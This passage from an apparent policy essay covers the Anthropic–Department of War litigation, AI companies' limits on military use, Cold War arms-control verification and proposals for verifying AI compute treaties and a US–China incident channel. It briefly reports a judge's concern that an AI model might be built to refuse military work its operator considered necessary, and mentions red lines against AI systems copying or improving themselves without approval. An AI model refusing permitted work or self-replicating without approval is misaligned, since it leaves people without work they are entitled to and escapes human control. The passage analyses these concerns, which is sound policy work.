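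Two courts have since reached different results under separate laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond first. She accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's exclusion under the other law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority required only a reasonable concern about the risk, whatever Anthropic's motives. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law required malicious intent. She had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk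 Label*.

The case is ongoing. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

The courts also emphasised different technical facts. Lin relied on unrebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, or change or switch off a model that the department has installed. The appeals court was concerned with the model's design, and ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as finding it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might build Claude to refuse work that the department considered necessary. Both points can be sound, because the department receives a fixed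 model each time but depends on Anthropic for the next one. The department's tests before deployment should catch most refusals, though perhaps not one that appears only in unusual combat conditions.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but should not keep control over lawful military uses of a technology as important as AI. This is a serious democratic argument, since voters did not choose Amodei. But the department could have addressed this concern by buying from another company. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials argue that companies will be reluctant to set safeguards if the department can punish them for any it dislikes. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment*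 (2026), a defence bill before Congress would forbid the department from designating an American company as a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. The bill would protect a company's right to refuse those terms without requiring the department to accept the company's limits.

### OpenAI, Google and the making of norms

OpenAI's usage policy banned all military use until January 2024. Hours after the department's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. It accepted all lawful uses, but said it would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or let its models direct autonomous weapons. It planned to enforce these limits by keeping the models in the cloud, applying its own safeguards and involving its own staff.

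In a message to his employees, Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater". That was unkind, but his criticism of the contract had some merit. The weapons clause applied only where law, regulation or the department's own policy required human control, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each target. The government could therefore loosen OpenAI's limit by changing its own policy, but it needed Anthropic's consent to change Anthropic's.

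In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let its contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but other contractors continued the work. Google dropped the promise in February 2025, and that December the Defense Department launched its AI platform, GenAI.mil, with Google's Gemini as the first model.

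The limits AI companies set on military use resemble supplier controls more than a taboo, since they do not persuade the buyer that an act is wrong and work only if all the main suppliers enforce them. Hegseth could dismiss Anthropic's concerns largely because he had other suppliers. Anthropic's objection to autonomous warfare would also be much weaker once Claude became reliable enough for it. A lasting norm would need a reason that still applied to a very accurate machine, such as the view that a person should be accountable for each decision to kill.

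Still, the dispute started a public argument about two specific uses, which years of general principles had not done. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' rival. The stigma on nuclear weapons also drew on the objections of scientists who had worked on them, although those objections were not enough on their own to restrain governments.

### The case against limits

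Some supporters of military AI argue that it can make war less cruel. A drone that can tell a tank from a bus may kill fewer civilians than an artillery barrage, and a machine does not panic or take revenge. This is a good argument against banning all autonomy, particularly in weapons that shoot down missiles. But a weapon can accurately hit a target that nobody should have chosen. The law of war also requires an attacker to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and a program that recognises vehicles cannot judge whether an attack meets that test. And if software makes targets easier to find, an army may strike many more of them, so that total harm rises even as each strike becomes more precise.

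Deterrence is another reason to resist limits. China may be less likely to attack Taiwan if it expects American and Taiwanese forces to find and destroy its ships quickly, which AI would help them do. However, a weapon deters only an enemy who knows about it, and AI Frontiers points out that military AI is much harder to estimate from outside than ships and warheads, which can be counted. A government may therefore spend heavily on AI without deterring its rival, or may frighten the rival into acting early. Keeping a human in charge of nuclear launches would not weaken conventional deterrence, but a strict ban on autonomous drones would.

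Perry World House thinks people overstate the worry that AI changes too fast for any agreement to last. It argues that the relevant pace is that of armed forces, which absorb AI slowly, so an agreement reached now would govern capabilities that change over years rather than months. Militaries at war learn faster, as Ukraine's drone units have, so the argument applies better to nuclear command than to drones.

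The hardest objection to answer is that rivals would not comply. This objection is weaker for nuclear launch decisions, because a machine that could start a nuclear war by mistake would endanger the country that built it. A government should therefore keep humans in charge of those decisions even if its rivals don't. The objection is stronger for autonomous weapons, because jamming may disable drones that wait for human approval while an enemy's autonomous drones keep working. Governments would also want to know that the other side's weapons waited for approval, but they could not tell this by looking at a drone.

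## Checking compliance: from missile counts to computing power

The Cold War powers took more than thirty years to learn how to check each other's promises. Early on, they disputed how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the site of a tremor that might have been a nuclear test. An agreement on AI would raise similar questions about inspecting data centres.

### Three inspections or seven

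Underground nuclear tests were hard to police in the late 1950s because seismographs could not always tell them from earthquakes. Experts who met in 1958 concluded that a network of monitoring stations could police a complete test ban, with inspectors visiting doubtful sites if necessary. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) describes the resistance on both sides. Soviet leaders thought the inspectors would be spies, and American weapons scientists and officers expected the Soviet Union to cheat. McNamara recalled the military arguing that the Soviets could test behind the moon.

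One of the more serious doubts arose because a bomb shakes the ground much less if it explodes in a large enough cavity. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that nobody knew how hard it would be to build such a cavity and contain the explosion. Opponents of a ban assumed it would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and how much a country would lose if caught.

In December 1962, soon after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three inspections a year. He thought he was accepting an American offer. The Soviets said the American negotiator Arthur Dean had suggested two to four in an informal talk with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, held without an interpreter. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. In January the two sides met ten times and exchanged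 technical details, including a list of 73 Soviet seismic stations, before the Soviets ended the talks (U.S. State Department's *258. Editorial Note*). The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported at the time that the Americans had come down to seven by March, but the Soviets would not go above three.

The difference between three and seven inspections mattered. Suppose that seismographs left 70 tremors a year unexplained, and that five of them were secret tests. Inspectors who picked sites at random would have about a 20 per cent chance of finding at least one test with three visits, and about a 42 per cent chance with seven. They would do better by picking the most suspicious sites. But no calculation could show that 42 per cent was enough and 20 per cent was not. Daley treats both governments' numbers as political judgements about how much doubt to accept.

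On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections. He compared American assurances about spying to a cat's promise to eat only the mice and leave the bacon. The negotiators then dropped underground tests from the test ban, which removed the need for inspectors, and finished the treaty within ten days.

The partial ban greatly reduced fallout, but it also removed the most visible reason for public protest. Kennedy had won his generals' support by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests, and such tests continued for three decades. Verification improved in the meantime. A 1996 treaty bans all tests, and its worldwide network of sensors picked up North Korea's small first test in 2006. The treaty has still not entered into force because several governments, including the United States, have not ratified it. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026)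 argues that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and the history of the test ban supports this.

### Satellites, then inspectors

Satellites let the superpowers check some limits without visiting each other. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, compare two similar attempts to freeze strategic weapons, one that failed in 1964 and one that led to the SALT agreement of 1972. They attribute the difference to better satellites. Missile silos take months to dig and don't move, so analysts could count them in photographs. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its missiles from them.

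This method also determined what the two sides could limit. A satellite photograph can show a silo but not how many warheads the missile inside carries. The SALT II treaty of 1979 therefore used a counting rule. If either side had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying the largest number tested. The rule overstated some missiles' loads, but each side could apply it by monitoring the other's test flights. The US Senate never approved the treaty, though both governments largely kept to its limits for some years.

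Satellite images also revealed a serious breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In 1983, American analysts spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside the Soviet Union, where the treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials said it tracked objects in space. They admitted the violation only in 1989, and then took the radar down.

The missiles covered by the INF Treaty of 1987 were harder to watch, because they travelled on trucks and could move at night. In the first round of talks, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in American factories, giving them access to stealth technology and industrial secrets, and concluded they could not accept their own proposal.

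The final treaty let inspectors visit listed sites at short notice, count the missiles and watch their destruction. Each side could also station inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made the permitted SS-25, whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors used a sensor to check what left the gate without learning the SS-25's technical details. At missile bases they could tell the two missiles apart by measuring neutrons, because the SS-20's three warheads gave a different pattern from the SS-25's single warhead. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) describes this method. The Soviet leadership had concluded that its generals resisted inspection mostly to hide waste and incompetence. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

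New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each and allowed 18 inspections a year. The two governments exchanged lists of their missiles with serial numbers, and an inspector could pick one missile and have its nose opened. The hosts could cover each warhead, so the inspector could count the warheads without seeing their design.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the strongest verification systems, although he finds several in earlier and weaker ones, such as the IAEA's failure to find Iraq's secret sites. This is encouraging, but Baker counts only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and nobody can count undiscovered violations. One known attempt involved a banned Russian cruise missile, which American intelligence found after INF inspections ended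 in 2001. The United States left the treaty over it in 2019.

Good verification did not save New START either. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia then refused to resume them. It suspended its participation in 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Kroenig and Marine (2026) write in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* that the world has no enforceable limits on nuclear arsenals for the first time since the 1970s.

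### How much a check can safely reveal

Coe and Vaynman explain why arms control agreements are rare. A check has to reveal enough for the other side to notice cheating in time, but the same access may reveal where a country is weak. If the other side could exploit that weakness in a war or an arms race, the country is safer refusing the check, even if it does not intend to cheat.

They set this out in a model of one government that might secretly arm and another that watches it. In simplified form, a government keeps the agreement if

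(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects it if it has not succeeded. S is the value of the agreement, which the cheat loses whether it succeeds or is caught. G is the advantage of succeeding over being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying.

Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 4, G is 10 and k is 0.2. The agreement then holds if the chance of detection is at least 11 per cent. If G, the advantage from successful cheating, doubles to 20, the chance of detection must be at least 39 per cent. Suppose also that any check with more than a 30 per cent chance of detection would expose a dangerous weakness. An agreement is then possible in the first case but not in the second, even though both governments would prefer an agreement to an arms race.

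Without that upper limit, the two sides in this model could always reach a workable agreement by adding more inspections, however tempting it was to cheat. So fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why arms control is rare. There must also be a reason to refuse inspections.

Negotiators between the world wars faced this problem with aircraft. Battleships were easier to limit, because spies and newspapers would almost certainly notice one being built. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military models, and only inspectors would notice. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen. In Iraq in the 1990s, inspectors needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that concealed his weapons programmes. That office also protected him from assassination, and the United States was trying to help his opponents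 overthrow him. He obstructed the inspectors long after he had suspended the programmes, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

The three rivalries that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Their cases are therefore important, but this trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending. The trade-off also explains some disputes better than others. It explains why Khrushchev disliked inspections, but four more visits a year to remote earthquake zones could hardly have exposed much. Domestic politics probably explains more of the gap between three and seven inspections a year, since Kennedy needed the votes of senators who distrusted the Soviet Union.

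### What inspectors could check about AI

Help Net Security points out that inspectors could not tell, even from a model's weights and code, whether it would obey a launch order it was supposed to refuse. Most proposals therefore rely on checking the chips that train and run models. Such checks would help much less with verifying promises about how an army uses its models.

In his report, Baker is optimistic about checking chips, provided that governments have mechanisms built into the chips that keep the owner's data private, and a limited inspection system that they could expand quickly later. He matches each of three difficulties (secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedent) with a nuclear agreement that overcame a similar one. But an AI agreement would face all three at once, which weakens the comparison.

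Governments would begin with a register of chips. Each factory would report the chips it made, and the chips' owners would report where they installed or resold them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and think this would work for new chips, because so few factories can make them. Chips already in use would be harder to register. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. It could trace 15.7 million to their owners, but the data centres it had identified held only 15 per cent of the total. Epoch looked for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies could find more.

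A register also has to stay accurate after a chip leaves the factory. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted computers nearby. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres away along the cable. The owner can delay a reply but cannot speed up the signal. The method is new but much less intrusive than an on-site inspection.

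Developers would then declare large training runs in advance, listing the chips they planned to use and the total number of operations. A declaration would not prove compliance, but inspectors could compare it with the chips' electricity use and network traffic. Declarations would also simplify enforcement, because any large undeclared run would be a breach, whatever the model was for.

Developers would also keep records that they could not secretly rewrite. A computer can reduce any file to a short string called a hash, which changes completely if anyone alters the file. If a developer hands over the hashes of its records during training, inspectors can later ask for a few of the records and check them against the hashes, and the developer does not have to reveal the rest.

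But the records also have to be true, which is hard to establish if neither side trusts the other's equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters and leaves a group of chips, without relying on a processor that both sides must trust. A design published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, similarly takes its evidence from taps on the network cables. Inspectors would repeat random samples of the recorded work in an isolated facility to see whether the results match.

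In a discussion of *A system overview* on the forum LessWrong, a critic replies that exact repetition is far harder than it sounds. Small differences in the software or in the order of calculations change the result, and companies do not publish much of the software. Engineers have made one model's answers exactly repeatable, but doing so for every training run would mean freezing or constantly retesting the whole system. Inspectors could accept near matches instead, but then somebody would have to show that cheating could not go undetected within the permitted difference.

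Chips could also provide evidence of how they were used. The manufacturer would build a secret key into each chip, and the chip would regularly use it to sign a record of the program it had run or a hash of the model. Inspectors could check the signature without seeing the model. This would be cheap to run and fairly private, but both sides would have to believe that the manufacturer had not kept a copy of the key and that the owner had not tampered with the chip. China would have particular reason to doubt a signature from an American chip.

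So inspectors would still have to visit data centres, but they would not need to examine every chip. If 1 per cent of a site's chips took part in a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, provided that the owner could not swap chips before the inspectors arrived. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. The most demanding audits, which would look for active deception, are not yet feasible. Uppsala University (2026) suggests dividing the work as nuclear agencies do, with constant remote monitoring as the main check and visits as a backstop.

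All of these checks work on chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could control known sites fairly reliably, if only by cutting the power, but they expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal and political obstacles, so their optimistic conclusions assume that governments would let inspectors in.

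### Why a fixed threshold weakens

An H100 can carry out about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, but it spends part of its time waiting for data, so 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, a training run at the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish it in about 29 days.

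A site with 10,000 chips, which might be just small enough for satellites to miss, would need about 289 days to cross the threshold. That would give spies or whistleblowers a chance to expose the cheating. But if better training methods halved the necessary computing power every year, reaching the same ability would soon take far fewer chips or much less time.

| Operations needed for the same ability | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips |
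|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> today | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> after one year | 14 days | 145 days | 4.0 years |
| 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> after two years | 7 days | 72 days | 2.0 years |
| 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> after three years | 4 days | 36 days | 362 days |

After three years, a developer could build the same model with an eighth of the permitted computing power. Governments could lower the threshold to keep up, but they would then have to look for sites with 1,000 chips, which use about a megawatt and are easy to mistake for ordinary buildings. Inspectors could also review the methods used on monitored chips and stop dangerous new methods from spreading there. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that this would not stop researchers from developing better methods in small secret data centres and using them there.

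Developers can also split up a training run. Ten hidden sites with 10,000 chips each would finish a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 29 days with perfect coordination, or in 36 days if slow connections wasted a fifth of their computing power. Or one company could train a model up to 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and pass it to another company to finish, so that each stayed below the limit. A rule can require inspectors to add up all the operations used to train a model, but they would have to trace its history across companies and countries.

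A limit on training also does not cover the computing power a model uses afterwards. Many recent models solve harder problems if they can generate long chains of reasoning or try many answers, so their owner can make them more capable without training them again. Training and use are also becoming hard to tell apart from outside. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by producing large numbers of answers, and much of this work looks the same to an observer as serving customers.

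Training computation still has some use as a warning sign, because the largest runs need a lot of equipment and leave evidence before the model exists. But the threshold measures danger less well every year, whereas a missile that INF inspectors counted in 1988 was just as dangerous in 1991.

### When solving one problem worsens another

Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, argues that the problems of checking AI make one another worse. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size and let a joint secretariat monitor it. The two countries would have to warn each other but not limit what they built. He thinks this is plausible if neither expects a short lead to give it lasting dominance, because each would avoid having to react to surprises.

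Suppose American officials then asked for hourly records of how Chinese chips were used, to make sure nobody had hidden a training run. With good enough software, they might also learn when a laboratory ran its experiments, how often its equipment failed and how fast China could redirect chips to military work. China would fear this and offer only weekly totals. Opponents of the agreement in Washington would point out what weekly totals could miss and demand more access, which would increase China's fear of spying. Better analysis might catch more cheating, but it would also extract more secrets from the same records, including those from years earlier.

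This combines Coe and Vaynman's trade-off with the politics of the test ban. Data centres seem especially exposed to it, because the same chips may serve customers, researchers and intelligence agencies. However, Daley reasons that his loop is possible but has not measured it, and the INF Treaty shows that negotiators can sometimes escape it. They went from "anytime, anywhere" inspections to a sensor at one factory gate, which was less intrusive but still good enough.

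Daley's first remedy, "filterability", follows the same idea. The equipment should reveal whether a party is complying and as little else as possible, and the inspected country should be able to check what the equipment recorded and passed on. Under New START, cloth or metal covers on warheads did this. Software is harder to trust, because a country has to consider what a rival could infer by combining many small disclosures with satellite images and other intelligence. Researchers have reduced such leaks in six narrow test tasks, but not in a whole system facing a hostile government.

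He also wants independent teams to test the ways a country might cheat, under assumptions both sides have accepted in advance. Opponents could then no longer defeat an agreement just by imagining a new way to cheat, as they could in 1963. The teams would have to publish each method's chance of success, but not instructions for using it. This would narrow the argument, though it would not settle how much risk was acceptable.

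Detection also has to come early enough to matter. If inspectors needed a month to get into a data centre, 100,000 chips could finish a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations first, and somebody could copy the model to another country. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties agreed beforehand, such as extra inspections or loss of market access. But a fast procedure also gives the other side more opportunities to spy on short notice.

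Governments could start testing such methods before they agree on any limits. In August 2026 Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, urged the United States to speed up work on verification so that it would be an option later. Scientists from many countries spent two decades developing and testing methods used in the 1996 nuclear test ban. Daley doubts that AI allows that much time and proposes short rounds of testing that governments revise as they learn.

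The joint experiment of 1988 is a quicker precedent. American scientists measured an underground explosion at the Soviet test site, and Soviet scientists measured one in Nevada. Two treaties limiting the size of underground explosions had gone unratified since the 1970s, partly because of American doubts about verification. Both governments ratified them in 1990, after adding new rules for on-site measurement.

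## Hotlines, incident agreements and scientists' channels

A government can warn a rival about a missile test or an accident without admitting inspectors. The Cold War powers set up several channels for such warnings, mostly after scares made them realize how easily they could misread each other. Scientists also had their own channels, and some of the ideas they discussed there later appeared in treaties.

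### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took roughly half a day to reach Kennedy in full. On 28 October 1962, Khrushchev was in such a hurry that he had Radio Moscow broadcast his agreement to withdraw the missiles. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct link, which opened that August.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow was a teletype line, not a telephone, because a written message is harder to mistranslate than a spoken one and gives the reader time to think. Leaders wrote in their own languages. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link as a backup, and operators sent test messages every hour. People accidentally cut the cable several times, and satellites became the main link in 1978.

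Leaders first used the hotline in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards it. He told Kosygin what the aircraft were for, so that Soviet officers watching them would not think the United States was joining the war. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not halt its advance into Syria. Johnson replied that he was pressing Israel to stop. He also moved his fleet closer to Syria, and the fighting ended that day.

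During the October 1973 war, Leonid Brezhnev used the hotline to complain that Israel was breaking a ceasefire. His most alarming message, a threat to send in Soviet troops without the United States, came the next day through his ambassador. The United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide and let Soviet intelligence find out. Leaders may also lie on a hotline. In 1979, after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan and killed its leader, President Carter protested over the hotline, and Brezhnev answered that the Afghan government had invited them.

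The *Liberty* message is the best evidence that the hotline was useful, because it explained a military movement the other side could see and might have misread. We do not know what the Soviet Union would have done without it. The other messages mostly show that leaders can use a fast line to send threats and excuses as easily as reassurance.

### Ships and manoeuvres

The American and Soviet navies followed each other closely in the 1960s, and their captains sometimes steered at each other's ships to see who would turn away first. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier.

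Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972, ships that followed one another had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews could not aim guns or missiles at the other side's ships in mock attacks, or shine searchlights at their bridges. The navies also agreed on signals to announce what a ship was about to do. They passed complaints through their attachés, and their admirals met every year to review them.

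By the usual count, serious incidents fell from more than a hundred a year in the late 1960s to about forty in the early 1980s. Détente may explain some of the early fall, but the number stayed down in the early 1980s, when relations were very bad. Both navies wanted to protect their ships and crews, and admirals could settle a complaint without involving politicians. The agreement did not settle disputes over where ships could go. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered waters the Soviet Union claimed.

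On land, armies worried that an exercise might turn into an invasion. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 governments promised 21 days' notice of manoeuvres in Europe involving more than 25,000 troops. They could invite foreign observers but did not have to. In 1981, while the trade union Solidarity was defying Poland's communist government, the Soviet Union held a huge exercise near Poland and left the number of troops out of its notice.

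A 1986 agreement in Stockholm tightened the rules by lowering the threshold to 13,000 troops and giving members the right to carry out inspections that the host could not refuse. The Soviet Union thus accepted inspectors on its soil a year before the INF Treaty. The Vienna Document, adopted in 1990 and last revised in 2011, added a yearly exchange of information about armed forces.

Russia found ways around these rules. In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for an exercise, just below the level that would have required them to invite observers, and many Western officials thought the true number was far higher. In February 2022 Ukraine formally asked Russia to explain the forces gathering on its border, as the Vienna Document allowed, and got no satisfactory answer. Russia invaded within two weeks, and in 2023 it announced that it would stop sharing information about its forces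 under the document.

The document did not prevent the war, and a duty to send notices is unlikely to stop a government that has decided to attack. But Russia's failure to answer was a warning. Such rules are useful even when a government breaks them, as long as others act on the warning.

### The risk reduction centres

The hotline was for leaders in a crisis, so the United States and the Soviet Union needed a separate channel for routine notices. In September 1987 they agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in the State Department and the Soviet Ministry of Defence. Senator John Warner, who had signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement as navy secretary, was one of the idea's sponsors. The centres opened in 1988 with staff on duty around the clock, and mainly exchanged standard forms about missile launches, treaty inspections and the movement of weapons. Under New START alone, the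 United States and Russia sent each other more than 25,000 notices.

When missile launches are announced in advance, analysts do not have to guess their purpose. Russia stopped sending New START notices in 2023 but said it would continue to announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. It had an obvious reason to continue, because it did not want the United States to mistake a test for an attack.

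Advance notice of a launch is useless if it doesn't reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after telling Russia in advance, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and aides brought President Yeltsin the briefcase from which he could order a nuclear strike.

In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. President Obama used the link on 31 October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election, according to War on the Rocks. By then hackers had taken Democratic Party emails, and new batches kept appearing in public until just before the vote. The message may have deterred tampering with the vote count, though nobody knows whether Russia planned any.

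### Pugwash and the arms controllers

Twenty-two scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash in 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons, as Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had urged two years earlier. The participants spoke privately and for themselves, not their governments, so they could try out ideas without committing anybody to them. The Soviet participants needed their government's permission to attend, which made some Americans dismiss the meetings as propaganda but also meant that the Soviets could report back to people with power.

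At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists privately proposed putting sealed, automatic seismic stations on each other's territory to reduce the need for inspectors. Khrushchev took up the idea that autumn and offered to accept three stations.

In *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Emanuel Adler studied an epistemic community, meaning a network of experts who share beliefs about causes and effects and about what policy should achieve. Its members were American scientists and strategists, Schelling among them, who concluded in the late 1950s that even enemies have a common interest in making a first strike pointless. They therefore thought that missiles able to survive an attack were fairly safe and that defences against missiles were dangerous.

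According to Adler, these ideas became policy because several members of the group joined or advised Kennedy's government. The ideas then spread to the Soviet Union through Pugwash, a smaller Soviet–American study group and official talks. At a Pugwash meeting in India in January 1964, Americans argued against missile defence to Soviet colleagues, who found the argument bizarre. Kosygin still found it bizarre in 1967, when he angrily told McNamara that defence was moral and attack was not. His government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972.

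The sequence fits Adler's theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation, Soviet self-interest. By 1972 the Soviet defences around Moscow worked poorly and the United States was building a better system, so the Soviet Union had good reason to want a limit whether or not it accepted the reasoning behind it. Adler wrote when most of the relevant Soviet records were closed, so he can trace the ideas better than he can show their effect on Soviet decisions. The ideas probably mattered most in helping two governments with converging interests work out what to trade.

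The evidence from 1986 is firmer. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, agreed with an American environmental group to let American scientists install seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site. They were taking measurements there by July, two years before the official joint experiment. But a scientist with access to a leader can also promote weapons programs, as Ovchinnikov did when he won money for germ weapons.

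### AI scientists from China and the West

The nearest present equivalent to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in October 2023. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing. When they met in Beijing in March 2024, they cited Cold War scientific contacts as a precedent and agreed on red lines for AI systems, such as copying or improving themselves without human approval and helping people build weapons of mass destruction. Later meetings in Venice and Shanghai covered emergency plans and ways to verify that a system is safe.

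Yao has some standing with China's leaders (Xi praised his work in a public letter in 2024), so these ideas could reach them, as scientists' ideas reached leaders in Moscow. So far, no government has clearly adopted a proposal because the scientists made it. Chinese and American leaders both say that humans must control AI, but that principle is so general that they could have arrived at it by themselves.

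Early nuclear physicists also knew more about their weapons than today's academics know about frontier models. The people who know most about these models work for companies that treat much of that knowledge as a trade secret. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI and Anthropic had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in 2023. Such meetings are useful, but an engineer who explains in too much detail how to contain a model may also reveal how to build one. The experts also have no shared theory as definite as the one Schelling's group had. They largely agree on what an AI system should never do, but agree much less on how to tell whether a given system will do it.

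### The agreement of September 2026

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, and officials held a first round in Geneva in May 2024, as Fudan University recounts. They held no second round before Biden left office. President Trump agreed to new talks when he visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

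The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York in September and proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). A week later, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two countries agreed on a continuing dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, and on a separate channel for incidents.

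Each government published its own account, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026". China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the exchange would occur "in November". The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and kept writing "artificial intelligence".

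The difference in names is harmless if everyone knows the two terms mean the same thing. It would matter if a later text covered only "superintelligence" in the usual sense of a system far beyond human ability, because that text would leave out the AI agents that have caused trouble so far.

A bigger problem is that neither account defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which events would be serious enough to report or what a notification would contain. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count. The governments had also not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert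 Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

American officials wanted to set limits on the talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

### Shenzhen in November

Earlier in November Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel. He expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Trump and Xi then discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether that conversation was the promised exchange.

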